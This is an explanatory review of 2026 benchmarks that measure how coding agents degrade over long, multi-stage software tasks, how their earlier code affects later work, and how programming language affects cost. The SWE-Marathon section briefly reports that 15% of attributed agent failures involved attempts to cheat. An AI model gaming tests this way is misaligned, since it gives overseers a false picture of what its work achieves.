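StaminaBench, released by Sobal and colleagues in June 2026, measures how many change requests an agent gets through before failing. The best unaided average was 6.2 turns. The agent first builds a REST server, such as the booking service, which stores data and answers requests over HTTP, the protocol web browsers use. The first version has two or three kinds of record, such as users and orders. In up to 100 further turns, the agent is asked to add, rename or delete records and fields, link records to one another, or introduce calculated totals. If the agent gets far enough, the server grows to about 6,000 lines.

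A program keeps an exact description of what the server should do at every turn. It picks changes from a fixed set of types, sometimes with a language model's help, and rejects any invalid ones. It then updates the description and generates new tests from it. The tests send HTTP requests and check the replies, so they work with any programming language and any internal design. This avoids the mismatch between an agent's code and a reference solution.

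Seven open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, each attempted 20 scenarios in Python with several harnesses. GLM-5 passed 6.2 turns on average without feedback, followed by Kimi K2.5 with 3.8 and Qwen3.5-122B with 3.2. None of the other four averaged more than 1.4 turns with any harness. Nemotron Super averaged 0.3, so at least about two-thirds of its runs never got the first version right.

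These averages depend on how much work goes into a turn. The count includes the initial build, so 6.2 turns means the first version and about five requests. Each request bundles five separate changes, for a total of about 26. If the changes were independent and equally risky, a drift rate of 14% per turn would be about 3% per change, so an agent that fails within about seven turns could still get 97% of changes right.

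Most agents failed by not following the instructions exactly, often because they checked incoming data too strictly or too loosely. Others mishandled renamed fields or deletions that should also have removed linked records. One common mistake was to accept null, which marks a missing value, in a field that must have a value. In the booking service, the mistake might look like this:

```python
# Specification: "room" is a string and cannot be null.
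def room_is_valid(booking):
    room = booking.get("room")
    return room is None or isinstance(room, str)
```

This function handles every ordinary booking correctly, but it also accepts a booking with no room, which should produce an error. Failing the single hidden test for this case ends the run. Deleting `room is None or` fixes the bug. This mistake is harder to make in Rust, because a server that declares the field as a plain string would normally reject null while reading the request. The models still tended to get less far in Rust overall.

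In another failure, Devstral Small 2 made a reasonable design choice that nobody had requested. It had to add a text field called `activity_type`, but it restricted the field to a fixed list of values, so the server would presumably reject any others.

Sobal and colleagues suggest that agents pay less attention to the instructions as their context grows, even though the instructions stay in a file they can reread at any time. The results without feedback give this explanation only limited support, because many runs of the weaker models failed at the initial build, before a long history of requests could have distracted them. The researchers also had an agent sort the failures by reading the logs, and a mistake is easier to identify from a log than its cause.

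Agents got much further when they could see test failures and try again. The 6.2-turn average also isn't an upper limit for current agents. Sobal and colleagues left out closed models because of the cost, which they put at about $13,600 for one configuration with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and $22,700 with GPT-5.5. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 had a much lower failure rate in Cuadron and Gupta's chains, but those used different requests, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

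### Checkpoints and the quality of the code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) uses checkpoints to measure how far an agent gets. Each checkpoint extends the specification of a program the agent has already written. The current version has 36 problems, up from 20 in the first, with three to eight checkpoints per problem and 196 in total.

One problem starts with a command-line program that searches Python files for exact text or simple patterns. The second checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds searches based on the structure of the code, the fourth adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that builds assumptions about Python into every part of the first version will have a lot to rewrite at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth. The specification covers only the program's inputs and outputs, so the agent chooses the internal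 design and then has to build on it or rewrite it at later checkpoints.

Every checkpoint begins with a new conversation. The agent receives its existing files and the new specification, but not its earlier conversations. A bad decision can therefore affect later work only through the code, whereas a StaminaBench agent also carries a growing history of requests and tool output.

The hidden tests include all those from earlier checkpoints. Orlanski and colleagues report the share of checkpoints at which every test passed, the share at which all tests of the new requirements passed, and the share at which the core tests passed, meaning those for behaviour that the specification explicitly describes or shows. These are the results for five of the 15 models:

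| Model | Every test | All new requirements | Core tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 26.0% | 60.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.7% | 18.9% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 20.9% | 67.3% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 2.0% | 4.1% | 28.1% |

No model completed any problem from beginning to end. GPT-5.5 passed every test at 29 of the 196 checkpoints (14.8%) and met all the new requirements at 55. At 26 of those 55, the new part worked but something from an earlier checkpoint did not. The fault may have been there all along, or the agent may have introduced it while adding the new part. Subtracting the 14.8% from one does not give a drift rate, because the 196 checkpoints include some that the agent reached with code that was already broken.

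Claude Opus 4.6's results depend heavily on the unit of measurement and the grading. It has a METR horizon of about 12 hours, yet it passed every test at fewer than one in ten SlopCodeBench checkpoints, most of which would probably take a person much less than 12 hours. But METR's tasks have clear criteria for success, while SlopCodeBench agents have to infer unusual cases from a written specification and handle all of them correctly. On the core tests alone, the same model passed two-thirds of checkpoints.

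SlopCodeBench also measures decay in code quality. One measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicates of other code or match any of 137 patterns of wasteful code. The other is structural erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complicated. It builds on cyclomatic complexity, roughly the number of decisions in a function plus one. Each function has a mass:

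mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of a program's total mass that sits in functions with a complexity above 10, where a function's mass is its complexity times the square root of its line count. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 12 and 100 lines, and ten small functions, each with a complexity of 3 and 16 lines. The large function has a mass of 120, and so do the small ones combined, so erosion is 50%. The agent now needs to add 44 lines containing five decisions. If it adds them to the large function, that function's mass rises to 17 × √144 = 204 and erosion rises to 63%. If it puts them in a new function, erosion falls to 43%.

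Erosion increased over the course of 77% of the agents' runs, and verbosity over 75.5%. The agents' code was 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as the code in 473 open-source Python projects, and both measures grew several times faster. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents because their standard prompt told them only to solve the problem and keep track of dependencies. When Orlanski and colleagues added instructions about quality, the first version of the code improved, with verbosity down by up to about a third, but the code then deteriorated at the same rate as before. These prompts also raised the cost per checkpoint by about 12% and lowered correctness by 2.3 percentage points.

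The problems don't depend on a particular language, but Orlanski and colleagues ran them only in Python because of the cost. The correctness tests would carry over easily to other languages, but the quality measures would not. In Go, for instance, programmers usually check for an error after each call that can fail, and each check adds one to a function's complexity. A Go program could therefore score as more eroded than a Python program without being harder to maintain. The patterns used to compute the verbosity score would also need rewriting for each language's syntax.

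### Whole projects and millions of tokens

The largest tasks are in *SWE-Marathon*, for which Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) assembled 20 projects that they estimate would take experts between 40 and 400 hours. In one, the agent writes a C compiler in Rust and has to match the results of gcc, a standard compiler, on 896 tests. In another, it rewrites Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many servers, in Rust and is tested on about 3,600 cases. Others require the agent to build working copies of Slack and Excel. In most tasks, the agent can see some tests, but stricter ones are hidden. Each task has a human-written reference solution, which shows that it is possible.

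Desai and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model and harness five times on every task, for a total of 1,300 runs. Each combination succeeded in fewer than 30% of its runs. Agents had two to ten hours, depending on the task, and weren't told the limit.

Runs in SWE-Marathon averaged 27.2 million tokens, but the average is a poor measure of how much work the agents did. An agent that makes 270 calls with 100,000 tokens of context each uses 27 million, mostly by resending its history. The models wrote only about 0.5% of the tokens, or very roughly 150,000 per run. A few very large runs also raised the average. The median was 7.6 million and the maximum 877 million. Token use also depended on the harness. GPT-5.5's median was 0.4 million tokens in one harness and 4.8 million in another. Within each task, the fifth of runs that used the most tokens passed less often (8.3%) than the fifth that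 used the fewest (11.3%).

A pass rate on whole projects also doesn't show how far an agent got before failing. An agent whose compiler fails a few tests and an agent that never produces a compiler both score zero. Desai and colleagues had GPT-5.5 read the records of failed runs from half of the tasks and classify the 526 failures that it could attribute to the agent. In 42% of these, the agent submitted code that didn't work, and in 31% it ran out of time. Another 15% involved attempts to cheat. In 8% the agent stopped too early, and in 4% it failed mainly because it checked its work badly. Some agents got stuck, including one that made the same tool call 877 times in a row.

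Signs of inadequate testing appeared in 99.6% of these failures. Desai and colleagues conclude that better local tests could plausibly have exposed the faults before submission. That is reasonable, but signs found in nearly every failure don't help distinguish their causes. The figure would be more informative if compared with how often the same signs appear in successful runs.

SWE-Marathon covers six languages, but its results can't be used to compare them because the projects differ from one language to another. The Rust tasks include the compiler and the Kubernetes rewrite, while the TypeScript task is a new version of the web framework Next.js. A lower pass rate in Rust could therefore reflect the difficulty of writing a compiler rather than the language itself.

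Later scores in this series can't be compared directly with the earlier ones. In August 2026 the data company Mercor (2026) published an extension with 12 tasks, all copies of commercial products such as Calendly and Figma. GPT-5.6 Sol came first with an average pass rate of 74%, whereas scores on the original tasks had been under 30% a few months earlier. Most of the difference must come from the choice of tasks and the scoring, because GPT-5.5 scored below 30% on the original tasks and 73% on the new ones. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes another suite of this kind, from September 2026, with 34 tasks and up to 20 hours for each. The suite scores every run from 0 to 100%, so an unfinished project can receive partial credit.

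### From the stopping point to its cause

Knowing where an agent usually fails may be enough to decide how much work to give it. If it usually breaks something within six requests, a team can check its work after every two or three, whatever the cause. But to make the agent last longer, or to tell whether another language would help, the team needs to know the cause. The stopping point alone can't identify it, because compounding, harder local work and history dependence can all make an agent fail at the same point.

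In StaminaBench, the server gains records, links and rules as the turns go by, and the tests cover all of them, so an agent has more ways to fail at turn 30 than at turn 3 even if it works just as carefully. SlopCodeBench partly avoids this problem by reporting core tests for each checkpoint separately. The share of checkpoints that passed their core tests fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end. This decline can't be explained by old requirements adding to the test count, or by a long transcript, since each checkpoint starts a new conversation. The remaining explanations are that the later specifications may be harder or that the agents' own code may have become harder to extend.

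Repeating a late checkpoint from a reference state would help to separate them. Orlanski and colleagues don't replace the agent's code, because doing so would remove the effect of its early decisions, which they want to observe.

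## Whether an agent's earlier work makes later stages harder

The most direct way to test whether an agent's own code makes later stages harder is to give it the same stage twice, once starting from a reference state and once from its own code so far. If it does worse on its own code, the difficulty of the stage can't be the reason. Several groups made this comparison in 2026, and all of them found that agents usually do worse on their own code. Most of the loss seems to come from earlier mistakes that nobody fixed. It is less clear whether agent-written code that passes its tests also makes later work harder, and the two best studies disagree.

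### The same stage from two starting points

*CHAINSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) arranged 304 real bugs from 54 Python projects into 100 chains, nearly all of them three bugs long. Within a chain, the correct fixes touch some of the same files, functions or classes. Seven models attempted every bug in three ways. In the first, the agent started from code in which the developers' own patches had fixed all the earlier bugs in the chain. In the second, it started from code with its own earlier fixes, right or wrong, in a new conversation. In the third, it also kept its conversation from the earlier bugs. The agent went on to the next bug even if its fix failed.

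Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs from the reference state and 36.5% from their own code. Keeping the conversation barely changed this, at 36.9%. These averages cover each model with three methods of managing its context, and success per bug was lower on the agent's own code in all 21 combinations. In the 97 chains of exactly three bugs, the gap widened with each position. These are averages over the seven models:

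| Starting point | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference code | 55% | 63% | 65% |
| Agent's own code, new conversation | 56% | 35% | 22% |
| Agent's own code, same conversation | 55% | 35% | 23% |

Agents that started from reference code fixed more of the later bugs than of the first ones, so the decline can't be due to the later bugs being harder in themselves.

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger gap with larger stages. The benchmark, also presented at a conference as *EvoClaw*, divides the history of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each a group of related changes, such as moving a project to a new version of its database library. The agent receives each milestone after submitting all of that milestone's prerequisites. Leading models scored above 80% when each milestone was tested separately, starting from correct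 code. When agents built on their own earlier code, the best score was 38.03%, by Claude Opus 4.6. The largest fall was on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 93.2% to 21.1%.

Both groups chose or adjusted their tasks in ways that favour the reference state. Jin and colleagues first ran another model, Qwen3.7-Max, on each chain from reference code and kept only the chains in which it fixed more than half of the bugs. This makes sense because a bug that the agent can't fix from any starting point can't be used to measure the effect of earlier work. Deng and colleagues had a strong agent attempt each milestone separately and added missing details to the specifications until leading models scored 80% to 90%. They also replayed whole sequences to look for gaps. In ordinary maintenance, where some stages are too hard or too vague from any starting point,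 the drop would probably be smaller.

The milestones come from projects in Go, Rust, Java, TypeScript and Python, the widest range of languages in any of the continuous tests. But Deng and colleagues compare scores by project, and with seven projects in five languages, at least three languages have only one project each. Any difference between those languages could equally be a difference between the projects.

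### One failure counted several times

The share of chains in which the agent fixed every bug fell only from 20.0% to 17.0%, even though success per bug fell by 22 points. Using 20.0% as the predicted share gives a horizon residual of about log(20.0/17.0), or 0.16, which is small.

The two results are compatible because an agent completes a chain only if every fix in it succeeds, so a completed chain never builds on a failed fix. The 36.5% figure also includes bugs that agents attempted after failing an earlier one, and most of the loss seems to come from those bugs. The published averages allow a rough check. On their own code, agents fixed 22% of third bugs and completed 17% of chains, so most of the third bugs they fixed were in chains where they had also fixed the first two. These figures imply that agents fixed the third bug at most about 12% of the time after failing an earlier one,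 and at least 41% of the time after fixing both. Some of that difference must come from easy chains, where agents tend to succeed at every position.

An earlier failure can also lower a later score without making the later work harder. A bug counts as fixed only if the agent's change passes that bug's tests and leaves working behaviour intact. If the second bug's tests for working behaviour include one that checks the first bug, an agent that never fixed the first will be marked as failing the second, even if its fix for that bug is correct.

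In SWE-Milestone, the scoring can magnify this effect. A milestone's score is the harmonic mean of two numbers. Recall is the share of the tests for new behaviour that the agent gets to pass. Precision compares the tests it fixed with the previously passing tests it broke:

precision = (fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1)

An average milestone has 17 tests of new behaviour and more than 6,000 of old behaviour. Suppose an agent passes all 17 new tests, but a fault in shared code breaks 170 old ones. Its recall is 100%, its precision is 18/188, or about 10%, and its score is 17%. If it never repairs the fault, the same tests can lower its score at every later milestone. Deng and colleagues observed roughly this pattern. As the projects went on, agents kept adding new features at a fairly steady rate, but their precision stopped improving because old faults stayed in the code.

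Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) penalize a failure even more heavily in *EVOCODE-BENCH*. Their 26 tasks have 5 to 15 rounds each, 227 in total, and the agent keeps both its code and its conversation throughout. If it fails a round, the run ends and every remaining round scores zero. They also tested each round separately, starting from a reference state. For 12 of the 13 agents, the separate score was 22 to 40 points higher than the continuous one. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best separate score, 78.9%, but came third on the continuous test with 44.0%.

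An agent gets one attempt at each separate round but four at each continuous task, where it earns credit for a round if any of the four passes. The extra attempts raise the continuous score, so they can't have created the gap. At the first round, where both tests start from the same place, the continuous score is higher.

Stopping at the first failure has the opposite effect, and it could produce the whole gap even if an agent's earlier work did no harm. Suppose an agent passes 75% of rounds from a reference state, and working on its own code makes no difference. If every attempt at every round succeeds or fails independently, the best of four attempts at a nine-round task will earn about 65% of the credit on average. At the other extreme, the agent always passes some rounds and never passes others. Extra attempts then don't help, the agent gets no credit for anything after the first impossible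 round, and it earns only about 31% on average. The top two agents passed about 75% of rounds when tested on each separately, and earned 54.0% and 52.4% on the continuous test, which is between those two extremes.

Shen and colleagues' second argument is that the same agent could pass 57.0% of its failed rounds when it started from a reference state, and more than 80% of those after round 12. But most of the late "failures" seem to be rounds that the agents never attempted. The paper counts 2,931 failures at round 7, while its records of token use show only 699 runs passing round 6. The drift rate estimated from those records falls from 21% at round 1 (723 of 3,483 runs) to 7% at round 6 (54 of the 753 runs still going). These counts are approximate because they include some resumed runs. The fall doesn't show that long tasks become safer, because most of the weaker agents and harder tasks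 had dropped out by round 6. A fair test of the effect of earlier work would take the runs that reached round 6 and give the same agents the same round from a reference state.

### How one change spoils the next

Jin and colleagues looked for failures caused by the agent's own code in runs where the agent kept its full transcript while working on each bug. The agent failed 663 times on second and third bugs. In 318 of these cases (48%), it had fixed the same bug when starting from reference code. In the other 345, it failed from both starting points. Each bug was run only once in each condition, so some of the 318 failures will be due to chance.

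The researchers describe two ways in which an earlier fix can cause such a failure. One is overshoot, where the agent changes more than it should. In a chain from Amaranth, a Python toolkit for designing computer hardware, the correct fix touches four files, but the agent also rewrote three unrelated ones. The next bug involved two of those three files, and all eight of its tests failed.

The other is undershoot, where the agent changes too little. In a chain from MONAI, a library for medical imaging, the correct fix covers five files, but the agent edited only the two that the bug report named. A later test failed even though the agent had made the right change to the file in question, because that change relied on changes to the three files it hadn't edited. Where the researchers could trace a failure to a single shared file, undershoot was about nine times as common as overshoot.

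Undershoot isn't always the agent's fault. The MONAI report named two files, and a careful person might also have stopped there. Jin and colleagues accept that some of their later tests depend on things nobody could have worked out from the earlier bug reports. In those cases, the agent's fix may be good but different from the one the developers went on to build on.

Other failures clearly come from the agent's own earlier mistakes. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one in unidiff, a library that reads descriptions of code changes. Claude Code, running a DeepSeek model, had to add a function that accepts such a description as text. The developers' version treats the text like an open file. The agent instead split it into lines, which removed the line endings and made the hidden tests fail. The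 next task was to let another part of the library accept text too. The agent copied the developers' method and passed when it started from their code, but when it started from its own code, it copied its earlier method and failed for the same reason.

Mistakes of this kind were the most common in SWE-Milestone. Deng and colleagues had a model read the code changes made by Claude Opus 4.6 and trace each broken test to its origin. About 57% of the events came from faulty logic in the right place, rather than from something missing or unnecessary. This need not conflict with the nine-to-one result for undershoot, because Jin and colleagues measured something different. They compared the extent of the agent's edits with the developers', which can't reveal a wrong line in the right file.

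### Is code that passes its tests still harder to build on?

Pan and colleagues tried to distinguish code that is already broken from code that works but is hard to extend. They built 100 sequences of three changes from 50 Python projects and tested five coding systems, each with two models. The agent attempted each later change twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from its own, with the same instructions, limits and hidden tests. Every attempt began in a new conversation, so earlier work could affect it only through the code.

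The first change in each sequence serves as a control because both attempts start from identical code. On that change, the runs that would later use the agent's own code did 1.8 points better, presumably by chance. On later changes, agents did 5.6 points worse on their own code (95% interval 4.1 to 7.2). The loss was 4.0 points at the second change and 7.2 at the third. It was 14.0 points if the earlier tests also had to pass.

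They then divided the 1,996 later cases according to whether the agent's code already failed a test from an earlier change. The last two columns show success on the agent's own code minus success on the developers', in percentage points:

| Agent's code at the start | Cases | New change alone | New change and all earlier tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails an earlier test | 1,349 | −7.6 | −21.9 |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 | +2.3 |

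So about two-thirds of the later attempts began with something already broken. Agents rarely repaired it, and only 1.9% of those attempts ended with everything passing. The agents never saw the hidden tests, so they may not have known anything needed repair. Part of the −21.9 follows by definition, because the old failure counts against the new attempt. But the −7.6 measures only the new change, so an inherited fault does make the next piece of work harder.

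When the agent's code passed all the earlier tests, Pan and colleagues found no measurable disadvantage. They conclude that agents leave behind broken behaviour rather than code that is hard to maintain. They compared the two starting points experimentally, but the grouping depended on whether the agent's code had passed. Agents mostly produced passing code on changes they found easy, so the result may not extend to harder ones. The result is also less precise than it appears, because the interval for the new change alone runs from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 1.6 when the few changes that the agent's earlier work had already completed are left out.

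In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) reached a different answer with an experiment called CodeThread. They start with an existing benchmark problem and remove the contents of certain functions in the project. An agent writes those functions again from a description. The researchers keep its version only if it passes all the existing tests and doesn't already solve the benchmark problem. The agent then attempts the problem twice, once with its own functions and once with the human originals.

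Across four models and four benchmarks, agents did worse on agent-written code in 12 of the 16 combinations, better in three and the same in one. The largest fall was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of long changes to professional projects. The average loss was about 5.5 points when the published results are weighted by the number of problems. The loss was smaller for bug fixes (4.1) than for refactoring, which means reorganizing code without changing what it does (8.2). The problems cover ten languages, but the results don't support a comparison between them. On SWE-Bench Multilingual, which covers seven of them, every difference between the two versions was 3.1 points, or a single problem out of 32, judging by the percentages.

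The loss of 5.5 points for passing code is outside the interval that Pan and colleagues found, so the disagreement is probably more than chance. One possible reason is that Patel and colleagues tested older models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and newer models may write code that is easier to extend. Another is that each next problem in CodeThread is about the same functions the agent rewrote, whereas over a quarter of the later changes in Pan and colleagues' study were unrelated to the earlier ones. CodeThread's filter may also exaggerate the loss a little, because it discards any rewrite that already solves the next problem, and in those cases the agent's code would have been the better starting point. Finally, the models may have been trained on the human code and its later fix, which would help them on the human version in both studies, but more so on well-known benchmark problems.

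Patel and colleagues looked for whatever distinguished the problems that agents solved only on human code from those they solved only on agent code. The usual measures of complexity didn't help. What did was whether the agent had changed how a function treats bad input or errors. When it had, the odds that only the human version would lead to success were 1.8 times as high. In the booking service, such a change could be as small as this:

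```python
# Original: an unknown room name raises an error.
def find_room(rooms, name):
    return rooms[name]

# Agent's version: an unknown room name returns None.
def find_room(rooms, name):
    return rooms.get(name)
```

Both versions work for every room that exists, so the existing tests may well pass. But if the next request is to show users a message when they enter an unknown room, an agent that relies on the error to trigger the message will succeed with the original function and fail with the second. Differences like this account for only part of the loss. When the researchers had a model examine individual failures, it linked about a fifth of them to a change in error handling.

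This CodeThread finding is a correlation, since nobody deliberately varied the error handling. Pan and colleagues also found that structural properties, such as the size of a change or the number of other parts it affects, didn't predict which changes would hinder the next one. Orlanski and colleagues had shown that agents' code becomes more repetitive and tangled over a task. There is no good evidence yet that this decay makes the next stage fail, at least over two or three changes. It may matter over longer sequences.

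Code that passes its tests can still break when later changes are added. Pan and colleagues asked an agent to make a Python job-scheduling project run under Python 3, which no longer has the `xrange` function. The project's developers had defined `xrange` once for the whole file. The agent replaced it only in the places that the task used, and its code passed the tests for that change and the next. Later commits from the project's history added code that relied on the developers' definition. The agent's version lacked it, so eight of the ten tests failed at the third change.

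### What the conversation carries over

In the experiment with bug chains, keeping the conversation from earlier stages changed average success by less than half a percentage point, which suggests that the code an agent leaves behind affects later stages much more than the conversation does. GPT-5.5 was the exception, fixing 42.2% of bugs in new conversations and 46.8% when it could see the earlier conversation. The other six models gained little or nothing. Jin and colleagues point out that a longer memory can't undo damage already in the files.

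Shortening the conversation didn't help either. When agents kept the full transcript, their success per bug was 33% lower working from their own code than from reference code. The drop was 40% when a model summarized the older parts and 41% when separate helper agents viewed and edited the files. Summaries may leave out details that the agent needs later.

A conversation covering three bugs is fairly short, however, and the balance may change on longer work. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* tested this by having GPT-5.6 Sol rebuild whole programs.

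The 2026 study found that once the agent's progress had slowed, a chain of new sessions started faster than a resumed session. In long sessions, the agent tended to keep reworking its own code with little improvement.

Agents also benefit from being familiar with a project. In the first half of each SWE-Milestone sequence, they often needed fewer turns than they did for the same milestones tested separately, with a median ratio as low as 0.83, because they had already explored the project. The advantage disappeared later, when they had more of their own errors to track down.

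Errors in a conversation can lead to more errors even when there is no code to damage. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a simple task, looking up numbers and keeping a running total, and inserted wrong answers into the record of the model's earlier turns. The more errors this record contained, the more mistakes the model made later. This happened even with larger models, but models that reasoned before answering were largely immune. This is an experiment, because the researchers decided how many errors each model saw. The result may not apply to current coding agents, because maintaining software is very different from adding up numbers and these agents generally reason before they act.

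### Errors and recovery within a run

Evidence about single steps in real tasks is mostly correlational. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compares an agent's tool calls with those that successful runs of the same task have in common. After one call departs from this shared path, the next call is 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from it too. The first departure may well lead to the second, but a confusing part of the task could also cause both.

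The same caution applies to signs of struggle. In the tests by Shen and colleagues, runs that failed a round produced between 1.1 and 3.1 times as much text in that round as runs that passed it. The extra effort may have been a response to trouble rather than its cause. Deng and colleagues found the worst scores among agents that repeatedly edited the same files and rarely ran tests. Agents that tested a moderate amount scored best, and some weak runs tested constantly. These results don't show that making an agent test more often would improve its work, because the researchers didn't assign agents to test more or less.

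An analysis of failed command-line runs found that success depended on whether the agent recovered from its errors, not on whether it made any. This is also a correlation, but it fits the experiments on inherited code, where the largest losses came from faults that agents left in place. An agent that can repair its mistakes may have a high error rate at individual steps without having a high drift rate. It has to notice a mistake before it can repair it, and what it notices depends partly on the compiler, type checker and tests it can run.

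## The same task in different languages

The most direct way to test for a language effect is to change only the language and keep the model, harness and task the same. Several groups did this in 2026, nearly always on tasks that take an agent a few minutes. On those tasks, success rates were similar across languages, and the language mostly affected how much work the agent needed to do. In the one experiment with long sessions, agents made less progress in Rust.

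### A hundred change requests in three languages

Sobal and colleagues had seven open-weight models build and modify web servers in Python, JavaScript and Rust. Each model used the OpenCode harness and faced the same 20 scenarios and hidden HTTP tests in every language. The agent saw which tests had failed and had up to three attempts at each turn, whereas in the runs that averaged at most 6.2 turns, the first failure ended the run. With these retries, GLM-5 averaged 57.0 turns in Python and Qwen3.5-122B averaged 39.4.

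All seven models tended to get less far in Rust than in Python. The drop was statistically significant for Kimi K2.5, Nemotron Super, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Qwen3.5-122B. GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 tended to get further in JavaScript than in Python, but neither gain was significant with only 20 scenarios.

For each scenario, the significance test takes the difference in turns passed between Python and Rust. It then ranks these differences by size and checks whether those in favour of Python outweigh those in favour of Rust by more than chance would explain. Comparing the languages on the same scenarios removes the effect of some scenarios being harder than others, but not the randomness of the model. Across five runs of Qwen3.5-122B on the same scenarios in the same language, the average number of turns passed differed by up to about six or seven, so a gap of that size in a single model is weak evidence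 of a difference between the languages.

Sobal and colleagues didn't correct these results for testing seven models. But if language made no difference, seven tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce 0.35 false positives on average, so four significant results are hard to put down to chance. However, the seven results aren't fully independent, because a few scenarios that happened to suit Python would have affected every model.

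The researchers suggest that models' training data contains fewer web servers written in Rust than in Python or JavaScript. Three languages aren't enough to test this hypothesis, because Rust also differs from the other two in its strict compiler and slower builds.

A fault in the harness may also have contributed to the lower Rust scores of two models. Nemotron Super and Qwen3-Coder-Next tended to call tools while OpenCode was compressing their context, and OpenCode treated this as an error and ended the run. In one set of tests, this ended 8 of Nemotron Super's 20 runs and 5 of Qwen3-Coder-Next's. If compiler messages fill the context sooner in Rust, these two models would hit the fault earlier, and their lower scores would be a poor measure of how well they write Rust. Counting these endings separately for each language would show whether the fault affected the comparison.

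### What a language costs on short problems

Programming-contest problems are short enough to repeat in more languages and with stronger models. In *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026) had five models attempt the same 100 problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, for 2,000 runs in total. The programs only read input and print output, so the same tests work in every language. Agents had 40 turns and ten minutes per problem, with the build tools already set up. They could see and run all the tests, typically 22 per problem.

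Contest problems vary enormously in difficulty, and a hard one can take many times as many tokens as an easy one in any language. To keep this variation from hiding the effect of the language, Wu and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects model to each AI model's results:

log(output tokens) = baseline + language effect + problem effect + noise

The logarithm turns ratios into differences. If one problem takes 1,000 tokens in Python and 1,300 in Java, and another takes 20,000 in Python and 26,000 in Java, Java's language effect is log(1.3) both times. Python's effect is zero by definition, and raising e to the power of another language's effect gives the ratio of its token count to Python's on the same problem.

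The statistical model treats language as a fixed effect because the study compares these four specific languages. It treats each problem's effect as a random draw from a normal distribution, whose spread it estimates, because the 100 problems are of interest only as a sample of the problems that could have been drawn. Differences between problems accounted for 73% to 97% of the variation in cost, depending on the AI model. If the statistical model had left out the problem effect, the much smaller differences between languages would have been hard to see.

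The table gives each language's cost relative to Python and the share of problems for which the agent had a fully correct program at some point in its run.

| Model | Java cost | Rust cost | OCaml cost | Solved in Python | Solved in OCaml |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.85 | 1.07 | 1.44 | 84% | 62% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 1.21 | 1.20 | 1.69 | 84% | 77% |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.34 | 1.57 | 1.54 | 100% | 99% |
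| GPT-5.5 | 1.30 | 1.36 | 1.30 | 100% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.18 | 1.16 | 1.28 | 92% | 95% |

All the extra costs are statistically significant except Gemma's for Java and Rust. Success rates hardly depended on the language, with the clear exception of Gemma on OCaml. All five models had success rates in Rust within four percentage points of their Python rates, although agents had done worse in Rust in the long sessions.

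The measured penalty for OCaml is probably too low for the weaker models. When a run hit the limit on time or turns, Wu and colleagues counted only the tokens it had used by then, although finishing the problem would have taken more. This happened in 51 of Gemma's 100 OCaml runs but only 18 of its Python runs. A cap on turns distorts the average number of turns passed in the same way.

Languages can rank differently by total token use than by tokens used on a typical problem, because a few very hard problems account for much of the total. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used 28% more tokens in OCaml than in Python on a typical problem. But its total tokens, including those from failed runs, came to 5,648 per solved problem in OCaml and 6,099 in Python.

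Longer programs don't explain the extra tokens used in OCaml runs. For the three open-weight models, the median finished program was 190 tokens long in Python and 272 in OCaml, while the median run used 2,548 tokens in Python and 6,706 in OCaml. OCaml programs were also slightly shorter than those in Java or Rust.

The amount of training data doesn't explain it well either. Wu and colleagues point to The Stack v2, a large public collection of code, which has about 200 gigabytes each of Python and Java, 12 of Rust and even less OCaml. Yet Java cost 18% to 34% more than Python for four of the five models, and for three of those four, Rust cost about the same as Java despite having far less code in the collection. Something Java and Rust share, such as having to compile and declare types, may matter more than the amount of code. However, the makers of most of these models don't publish their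 training data, and The Stack v2 may be a poor guide to it.

### Stuck on the same compile error

To find out where the tokens went, Wu and colleagues recovered every version of the solution that an agent had saved and ran all the tests on it. They then compared each version with the one before. Here is how they would classify some changes on a problem with four tests, where P is a pass and F is a failure:

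| Label | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | PPFF | PPPP |
| Stay | PPPP | PPPP |
| Improved | PFFF | PPFF |
| Regressed | PPFF | PFFF |
| Churn | PPFF | PFPF |
| Broke | PPFF | FFFF |
| Stuck | PPFF | PPFF |

A program that doesn't compile fails every test, so an agent that replaces one such program with another is stuck. The researchers also had GPT-5 Mini label what the agent did between versions, such as fixing a bug whose cause it had named or going back to earlier code. They checked the labels by hand.

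In Gemma's OCaml runs, one stuck step followed another 1,196 times. In 31% of these cases, the agent went back to exactly the same code it had already tried. Of its failed OCaml versions, 92% didn't compile and 8% compiled but gave wrong answers, so the agent rarely found out whether its algorithm was right. On one problem it was stuck 14 times, going back and forth between two earlier attempts. The compiler kept reporting the mistake, but the agent couldn't work out what to change. Once it named the specific type error, the same algorithm compiled and passed every test.

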